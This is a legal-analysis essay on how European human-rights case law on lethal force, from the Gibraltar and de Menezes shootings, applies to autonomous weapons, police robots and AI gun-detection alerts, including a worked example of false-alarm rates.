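At the Gibraltar inquest, lawyers could ask the soldiers what they had seen and why they had fired. They could not question a classifier in this way, though its records may be better than a soldier's memory. Brehm mentions reports that control centres for remote-controlled guns near Gaza constantly record video of the area the guns cover. Such recordings could show what was in front of a weapon, but not why software picked out a particular person. This part of Musco Eklund's argument is strong against systems whose decisions nobody can reconstruct, but weaker against those that keep full records and that experts can retest with the same data.

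Musco Eklund also raises the problem of ethnic bias, which the Court has so far considered only in people. In cases such as the shooting of the two Bulgarian conscripts, it has required investigators to take reasonable steps to uncover any racist motive. A machine has no motives, but biased data could make it misidentify members of one ethnic group more often. She leaves open how the Court would deal with such bias.

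### The Council of Europe and "strict control"

The argument reached the Council of Europe, to which the Court belongs, three years later. In *Emergence of lethal autonomous weapons systems (LAWS)* (2023), a report for the legal committee of the Council's Parliamentary Assembly, Damien Cottier adopts Musco Eklund's reasoning on the East German border, planning, honest belief and proportionality nearly word for word (paragraphs 36 to 39). Those paragraphs leave out her points about defending the machine and investigating deaths.

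Musco Eklund objects that time passes between the weapon's launch and its use of force. Cottier's wording makes this argument less clear. He wrote that the timespan "would be insufficient" without supervision, which suggests that a longer delay would help. His report also concentrates on armed conflict and leaves police use for a separate report. Armed conflict is an odd setting for the argument, because humanitarian law often displaces the strict test of absolute necessity there.

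On 27 January 2023 the Parliamentary Assembly of the Council of Europe passed Resolution 2485, under the same title as Cottier's report, but did not adopt the argument itself. The resolution calls for clear regulation of autonomous weapons under Article 2, by standards no less strict than those for other weapons. It does not mention the Gibraltar case, the planning-and-control duty or honest belief. It calls for human control during development and at activation, when the commander must know enough about the weapon and the surroundings. It also accepts that further control may be necessary while the weapon operates. These provisions on human control are compatible with Musco Eklund's conclusions, but her legal reasoning remains in the rapporteur's explanatory memorandum. The Assembly's resolutions do not bind governments.

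Musco Eklund and Cottier both mistakenly rely on a duty to exercise "strict control" over operations that may involve lethal force, and Musco Eklund attributes it to the European Court of Human Rights. The words come from paragraph 151 of the McCann judgment, where the Court was summarising the families' argument. Similar language has some authority under a different treaty. Brehm quotes a 1982 comment on that treaty by the UN Human Rights Committee, which says that states must "strictly control and limit" the circumstances in which someone may lose their life.

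Paragraph 194 of McCann contains the duty to minimise lethal force, and in paragraphs 201 to 213 the Court looked for mistakes made before anyone fired. Some of those mistakes could easily recur with an autonomous weapon. Soldier G only suspected that the car contained a bomb, but the soldiers who fired were told that it did. Doubt may be lost in a similar way when a classifier reports an 85 per cent match and the weapon fires at anything above a preset threshold, because the remaining 15 per cent of doubt then has no effect. The soldiers were also trained to keep shooting once they opened fire, which left no opportunity to correct a mistake, and a weapon that nobody can stop has the same problem.

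But the correction weakens the argument somewhat, because "strict control" sounds like a requirement for people to stay in command throughout an operation, while "minimise" refers to how much lethal force results. A government could argue that a machine that shoots less often than frightened soldiers satisfies paragraph 194 better than they do. The best reply is that the Court also required the authorities to evaluate their information carefully and allow for error, and that each use of force must still be absolutely necessary. A low average number of deaths does not show that a particular death was necessary. The correction does not affect the steps about honest belief, defending the machine and the duty to investigate, because they did not depend on the phrase "strict control".

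### How much autonomy the law allows

Diplomats and campaigners usually discuss these questions in terms of meaningful human control, a disputed standard for how much people must understand, limit and supervise a weapon's use of force. The campaign group Article 36 introduced the term in 2013. As Cottier recounts, the group asked for adequate information about the target and the weapon, a deliberate human act to start the attack, and accountability for the result. Some campaigners want more, including full awareness of the target area at the time of the attack. Cottier considered that unrealistic because people have fired at places they could not see since at least the invention of the catapult.

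Brehm considers the scope for autonomous weapons "extremely limited" under human rights law, because outside the fighting in an armed conflict a person must take an active part in each use of force. She does not rule out a system that picks the instant to fire at a hostage-taker who is visible for a split second, provided that people supervise it constantly and keep it within very narrow limits. She would require continuous or at least frequent human control over each attack even in combat.

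Musco Eklund agrees that the need to consider each situation leaves little scope for autonomy, but she does not rule it out. In her view, limits on where and for how long a weapon operates, together with planning and supervision, could make some uses lawful. Her example is Phalanx, a gun system that protects warships from incoming missiles, usually where few civilians are present. She also thinks that meaningful human control is still too vague to base a treaty on.

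Brehm and Musco Eklund disagree about whether a person must consider each potential victim, or whether people can restrict a weapon's surroundings so tightly that any force it uses will be necessary. The minefield cases give Musco Eklund some support, because the Court asked whether the fences were good enough and did not condemn the mines simply because nobody decided when they would explode. But the injured children were not the people the army wanted to stop, so the Court did not have to decide whether the mines could lawfully have killed an intruder. For weapons aimed at people, Brehm's view fits better with a test that depends on what someone is doing at the time. Musco Eklund's best example is a weapon aimed at missiles, so the practical difference between their views may be small.

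*Programmed to Obey* (Shany and Shereshevsky, 2025) objects to autonomous weapons even if they follow humanitarian law better than soldiers do. That law permits soldiers to kill enemy fighters but never obliges them to, and some soldiers have held their fire on seeing an enemy naked and defenceless. A machine that attacked every lawful target would remove that chance of mercy. The paper argues that humanitarian law does not address whether a human must have this choice, so human rights law can fill the gap even in war.

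They acknowledge weaknesses in their case. The UN Human Rights Committee has raised doubts about autonomous weapons without deciding that the right to life requires human control, and states may not accept that human rights law governs targeting in battle. A large enough reduction in civilian deaths might also outweigh the loss of human choice, and engineers might build machines that sometimes hold back. Their argument complements the one from McCann more than it supports it. In peacetime policing, sparing someone who poses no threat is already a legal duty, so the freedom to show mercy matters most in war, where the McCann standard is weakest.

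As of December 2026, no binding treaty specifically regulates autonomous weapons. The British government has not considered one necessary. In a written answer about the Assembly's resolution, the Ministry of Defence told Parliament that existing international law, "particularly International Humanitarian Law", was appropriate for new weapons. It added that Britain had no fully autonomous weapons and did not intend to develop them.

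The Gibraltar judgment is existing law and binds Britain, so relying on existing law does not by itself answer Musco Eklund. The emphasis on humanitarian law is harder to defend. It may suit an international war, but soldiers carried out the Gibraltar operation in peacetime, on territory that Britain controlled. If soldiers used an autonomous weapon in the same circumstances, the government would have to show that the force was absolutely necessary, even if humanitarian law would have allowed it in a war.

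## Police robots and AI warnings passed to armed officers

Humanitarian law does not govern ordinary policing, so the police must meet the test of absolute necessity whenever they use force that may kill. A robot can use such force autonomously, or AI software can warn an armed officer that someone is dangerous and leave the decision to the officer. Lawyers have written mostly about robots, but armed police are already sent to people because of AI warnings, and these cases are much closer to what happened in Gibraltar.

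### Robots that use force

In 2016, police in Dallas killed a gunman with an explosive carried by a bomb-disposal robot. Spagnolo (2017), in *Human rights implications of autonomous weapon systems in domestic law enforcement*, notes that a person was steering the robot by remote control, so it was not an autonomous weapon. But Spagnolo expects police robots to become more autonomous, and asks what duties states would then have.

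If a person can step in, Spagnolo applies the test from *Osman v. the United Kingdom* (1998), under which a state is responsible if it knew, or should have known, of a real and immediate risk to the life of an identified individual. An operator who sees that a robot is about to kill someone must therefore stop it. Spagnolo argues that the duties to train officers and to plan for as little lethal force as possible follow from this test.

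The Osman test seems the wrong one for a robot that the police send themselves. Osman was about the police failing to stop a private person from killing, and its test is fairly lenient because the police cannot prevent every crime. When the police send the robot, the planning-and-control duty applies directly, and it also protects people whom nobody had identified as being at risk.

Spagnolo would require states to check constantly that unsupervised robots work properly and to review the ones they own. Spagnolo thinks a duty to work with manufacturers from the start of development would be a disproportionate burden. But a police force could at least refuse to buy a robot until it has seen the robot's test results.

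Akkuş (2022), in *Positive Human Rights Obligation of States*, is more optimistic about robots. They can carry less lethal weapons, so meeting the requirements on choice of weapon and precaution depends on whether the software uses force only on the right person. A robot that could do this as well as an officer would satisfy the duty. The training requirement is harder to apply to robots, because the Court requires officers to learn respect for human life, and a robot cannot value anything. Akkuş replies that a robot need not value life, provided its programming makes it hold its fire where a good officer would. The duty to train officers then becomes a duty to build robots that perform at least as well as officers do.

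Akkuş also sees no reason why the standard of honest belief could not apply to a robot that performed as well as a person, though Musco Eklund doubted that it could. Performance seems a poor substitute for honest belief, because it measures how often a robot is right, whereas the excuse depends on what one person believed when they made a particular mistake.

The article's abstract and conclusion contradict each other. According to the abstract, existing case law means that autonomous weapons cannot comply with the state's duties under the right to life. In the conclusion, Akkuş writes that existing case law does not show this. The rest of the article supports the conclusion, since its main doubts are about technology. Akkuş thinks software could need decades to understand a situation well enough.

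The late Christof Heyns, a UN special rapporteur on unlawful killings, proposed a similar comparison for war. In *Autonomous weapons in armed conflict and the right to a dignified life*, he compares machines with people in the same situation, because humans often break the rules too. He accepts that machines may avoid mistakes that people make out of fear or fatigue. But he thinks machines should not have the power to kill people, even if they choose targets better, unless humans keep meaningful control. He was at least as strict about policing. In a 2016 report on protests, he and another UN expert, Maina Kiai, wrote that officers must "remain personally in control of the actual delivery or release of force".

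### Can a robot judge when to shoot?

*A Hazard to Human Rights* (2025), by Human Rights Watch and a Harvard Law School clinic, makes the fullest recent case against police robots. It argues that a robot would miss cues such as tone of voice and facial expression, so it could not reliably tell whether force was necessary. A robot would also lack the judgement to decide how much force a threat justified, and it could not talk someone into putting down a weapon, which officers should try before they shoot.

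Some of these objections depend on present technology, as their wording partly reflects. A robot might misread a threat "at least at this point", and "at present" there is little prospect of one defusing a standoff as a human could. The second claim is already weaker, because AI can now hold a fluent spoken conversation. That does not show that it could calm a frightened man with a knife, but police could test this in exercises with actors.

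Other objections are meant to be permanent. Human Rights Watch thinks it unlikely that a machine could ever read people as well as people do, partly because it has no emotions and so could not predict anyone else's. This reason is weak because software might learn to recognise fear from voices and faces without feeling any. The group also argues that a machine lacks the natural human inhibition against killing. That lack may well be permanent, but the group accepts that the right to life does not require compassion as such. Compassion matters because it helps officers to show restraint. If software showed the same restraint without compassion, the remaining objection would be about human dignity, which is a separate argument.

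People facing an armed robot may not know how to behave, and the robot may classify their fear as a threat. Better sensors would only partly answer this objection, because the robot itself would be causing the behaviour it had to classify.

The best reply to Human Rights Watch is that a robot has no life to protect and can therefore wait longer before firing. The group concedes that a robot would feel no fear or anger, but even a calm officer facing a pistol may have only a second to decide. In *Bennett v. the United Kingdom*, a police officer had shot dead a man who was brandishing a cigarette lighter shaped like a pistol. If only a robot had been in danger, it could have waited to see whether he fired, and the police would have risked losing only the robot. A state that had such a robot available might struggle to show that shooting first was absolutely necessary.

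This is a good argument for sending robots, but a much weaker one for letting them decide. The Dallas robot had no life to protect either, and a person controlled it. A remote operator can wait as long as software can, and can answer questions at an inquest. Software's clearest advantage over the operator is speed, which is of little use when the aim is to wait. Waiting is also unsafe if the suspect is threatening other people, as the London police believed was the case in July 2005.

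### A doubtful identification in London

On 7 July 2005, four suicide bombers killed 52 people on London's trains and buses. Two weeks later, another group left four bombs on the transport network, but they failed. Early the next morning, police learned that one of the suspects might be living in a flat at 21 Scotia Road. The European Court of Human Rights' *Case of Armani Da Silva v. the United Kingdom* (2016) describes the police operation that followed.

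The police planned to watch the building, follow anyone who came out, and have a specialist firearms team stop them once it was safe. Surveillance officers were in place by about six, but the firearms team did not deploy until after 9.30. By then it had received two briefings. One officer told the team that it might have to use "unusual tactics", and another called the bombers "deadly and determined". Prosecutors later criticised the second briefing for not warning the team that some people leaving the building would not be suicide bombers.

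Jean Charles de Menezes, a Brazilian electrician, lived at number 17, which shared a doorway with number 21. Eight people had already left that morning without being stopped. When he came out at 9.33, an officer in a van suggested that "it would be worth someone else having a look". Surveillance officers followed him onto a bus. They described him as "a good possible likeness" to the suspect, and a few minutes later as "not identical". Every entry in their running log listed him as unidentified, but the control room came to believe he had been identified as the suspect. The leader of the firearms team heard over the radio that "it was definitely our man".

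At 9.59 the surveillance teams were asked for the percentage likelihood that he was the suspect. They replied that they could not give a percentage, but thought he was the suspect. The head of the teams did not pass on that some of his officers thought he was not.

Commander Cressida Dick, who was in charge, ordered officers to stop de Menezes before he got on a train. She later said she had meant "stop and detain". The police watchdog thought the firearms officers could not have understood "stop" in its ordinary police sense, because they believed they were chasing a suicide bomber. De Menezes was wearing a thin denim jacket and carrying nothing when he went through the barriers at Stockwell station, two minutes before the firearms officers entered. On the train, a surveillance officer pointed him out. Police pushed him back into his seat and pinned him down, and two firearms officers shot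 him several times in the head.

An inquest jury found in 2008 that the failure to pass on the surveillance officers' views accurately had contributed to de Menezes's death. It also blamed the lack of better photographs of the suspect and the failure to stop de Menezes before he reached public transport. As in Gibraltar, the people who fired had received a guess as if it were a fact. In London, though, the information had passed through several people, and none of them seems to have decided to call it certain.

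### What the Court decided, and what it did not

In 2007 a jury convicted the office of London's police commissioner of a health and safety offence, and the judge fined it £175,000, with £385,000 in costs. Prosecutors charged no individual officer. De Menezes's cousin, Patricia Armani Da Silva, complained to the European Court of Human Rights that the investigation could not properly assess the officers' beliefs and that English law made prosecutions too difficult. Her case was therefore "not – at least not directly – about how and why" de Menezes died, as the UK Human Rights Blog's *de Menezes* (2016) explained. The court found no violation by 13 votes to four, but it did not rule on the planning of the operation.

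The dispute over the officers' beliefs was about how reasonable a mistake must be. The coroner had explained that English law lets a person rely on an honest belief "even if the mistake was unreasonable". The Equality and Human Rights Commission, a British public body, wanted a stricter rule requiring officers to take reasonable steps to find out the truth before using lethal force. The European Court of Human Rights found no significant difference between the English rule and its own test of honest belief. The firearms officers had heard that de Menezes was one of the bombers and had seen a colleague point him out. They had, at best, five to ten seconds to decide.

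An officer who shoots after hearing that a camera has detected a gun would probably have the same protection. That protection might not apply if the officer knew the camera was often wrong, because it would be harder to accept that the officer honestly believed there was a gun. A police force could therefore protect its officers from prosecution by not telling them how unreliable its equipment was, but the state would still have to answer for the briefing, as it did in Gibraltar.

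If the Court had examined the planning, it would quite likely have found a violation. The police were under enormous pressure, but they had almost five hours between choosing their strategy and de Menezes leaving home, and they did not get the firearms team there in time to carry it out. The British government cited McCann to argue against prosecuting the officers, saying it would be unfair to blame "the last link in the chain" for failures in the whole system. The same argument is a good reason to hold the state responsible for its planning.

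The inquest showed why criminal law may not be enough. For manslaughter by gross negligence, one person's failings must be serious enough on their own, and a court cannot add several people's mistakes together. The Strasbourg court can consider all of them because it judges the state. This would matter for AI warnings, where a software supplier, a reviewer, a dispatcher and an officer may each make a small mistake.

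### "Gun detected"

Little scholarship applies McCann to officers acting on AI warnings. Spagnolo and Akkuş concentrate on machines that use force themselves. Human Rights Watch mentions video systems that companies market as able to spot weapons, but only as possible parts of a robot. It gives more attention to military software that suggests targets, which it does not count as an autonomous weapon because a human still decides. But Roff and Moyes (2016), in *Meaningful Human Control, Artificial Intelligence and Autonomous Weapons*, start from the premise that someone who presses "fire" because a computer indicates it, "without cognitive clarity or awareness", is not really in control.

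A false alarm in the United States shows how an AI warning can go wrong, though it is only an illustration because the European Convention does not bind the United States and nobody was hurt. On 20 October 2025, an AI system connected to the cameras at Kenwood High School in Baltimore County, Maryland, flagged a 16-year-old student who it calculated might have a gun. He had been eating a bag of crisps. The school system's security staff reviewed the alert and cancelled it after confirming that there was no weapon. The principal, unaware of the cancellation, reported the alert to the school's police officer, who called the local police. Officers arrived with guns drawn, handcuffed the boy and searched him.

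The security staff therefore knew that there was no gun before the police searched him. The principal knew about the alert but not the cancellation, and the officers were still responding to a report of a gun. Companies and governments often promise that a human will check what AI produces. Here a human did check and correctly ruled out a gun, but nobody told the armed officers. Similarly, the pilots over the road out of Grozny did not know about the refugees, although soldiers at a roadblock did.

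Even when a system works as designed, most of its alerts can be false. In a hypothetical example, cameras scan 10,000 people, two of whom are armed. The software detects 95 per cent of armed people and wrongly flags 0.5 per cent of everyone else. It will produce about two true alerts (2 × 0.95 = 1.9) and 50 false ones (9,998 × 0.005). Only about one alert in 27 is real, though the supplier could truthfully advertise a detection rate of 95 per cent.

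Now suppose that the same cameras watch a place where 200 people in 10,000 are armed. They produce 190 true alerts and 49 false ones, so about four in five are real. An officer would hear "gun detected" in both places, and couldn't tell from those words how rare guns are there, how often the software is wrong, or whether anybody has looked at the picture. If a reviewer in the first place threw out nine in ten of the false alarms and kept every true one, the chance that a remaining alert was real would rise from one in 27 to a little over one in four. Most of the people the police then confronted would still be unarmed.

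A confidence score does not solve this. The surveillance officers in London would not express their doubts as a percentage, whereas software can attach one to every alert. But a score of 90 per cent may mean only that the object closely resembles the guns in the training data. It does not mean that nine in ten such alerts are real, unless somebody has checked the scores against results from where the cameras are installed. The police can do this before they send out any armed officers.

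A planner who buys such a system can know in advance roughly how many false alarms it will produce. In the Moscow theatre case, the Court held that the more predictable a danger is, the greater the duty to guard against it. By that reasoning, a European police force would need a reliable way to tell officers that an alert was unconfirmed or cancelled, and would need to train them to approach people accordingly.

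One objection is that officers who expect a false alarm may react too slowly to a real gunman, and in a school a delay of a few seconds can be fatal. This risk is real, and a force that sent out every alert without checking it would increase it. But a one-in-27 chance of a gun is a good reason for officers to get there quickly, not to shoot a boy who reaches into his pocket.
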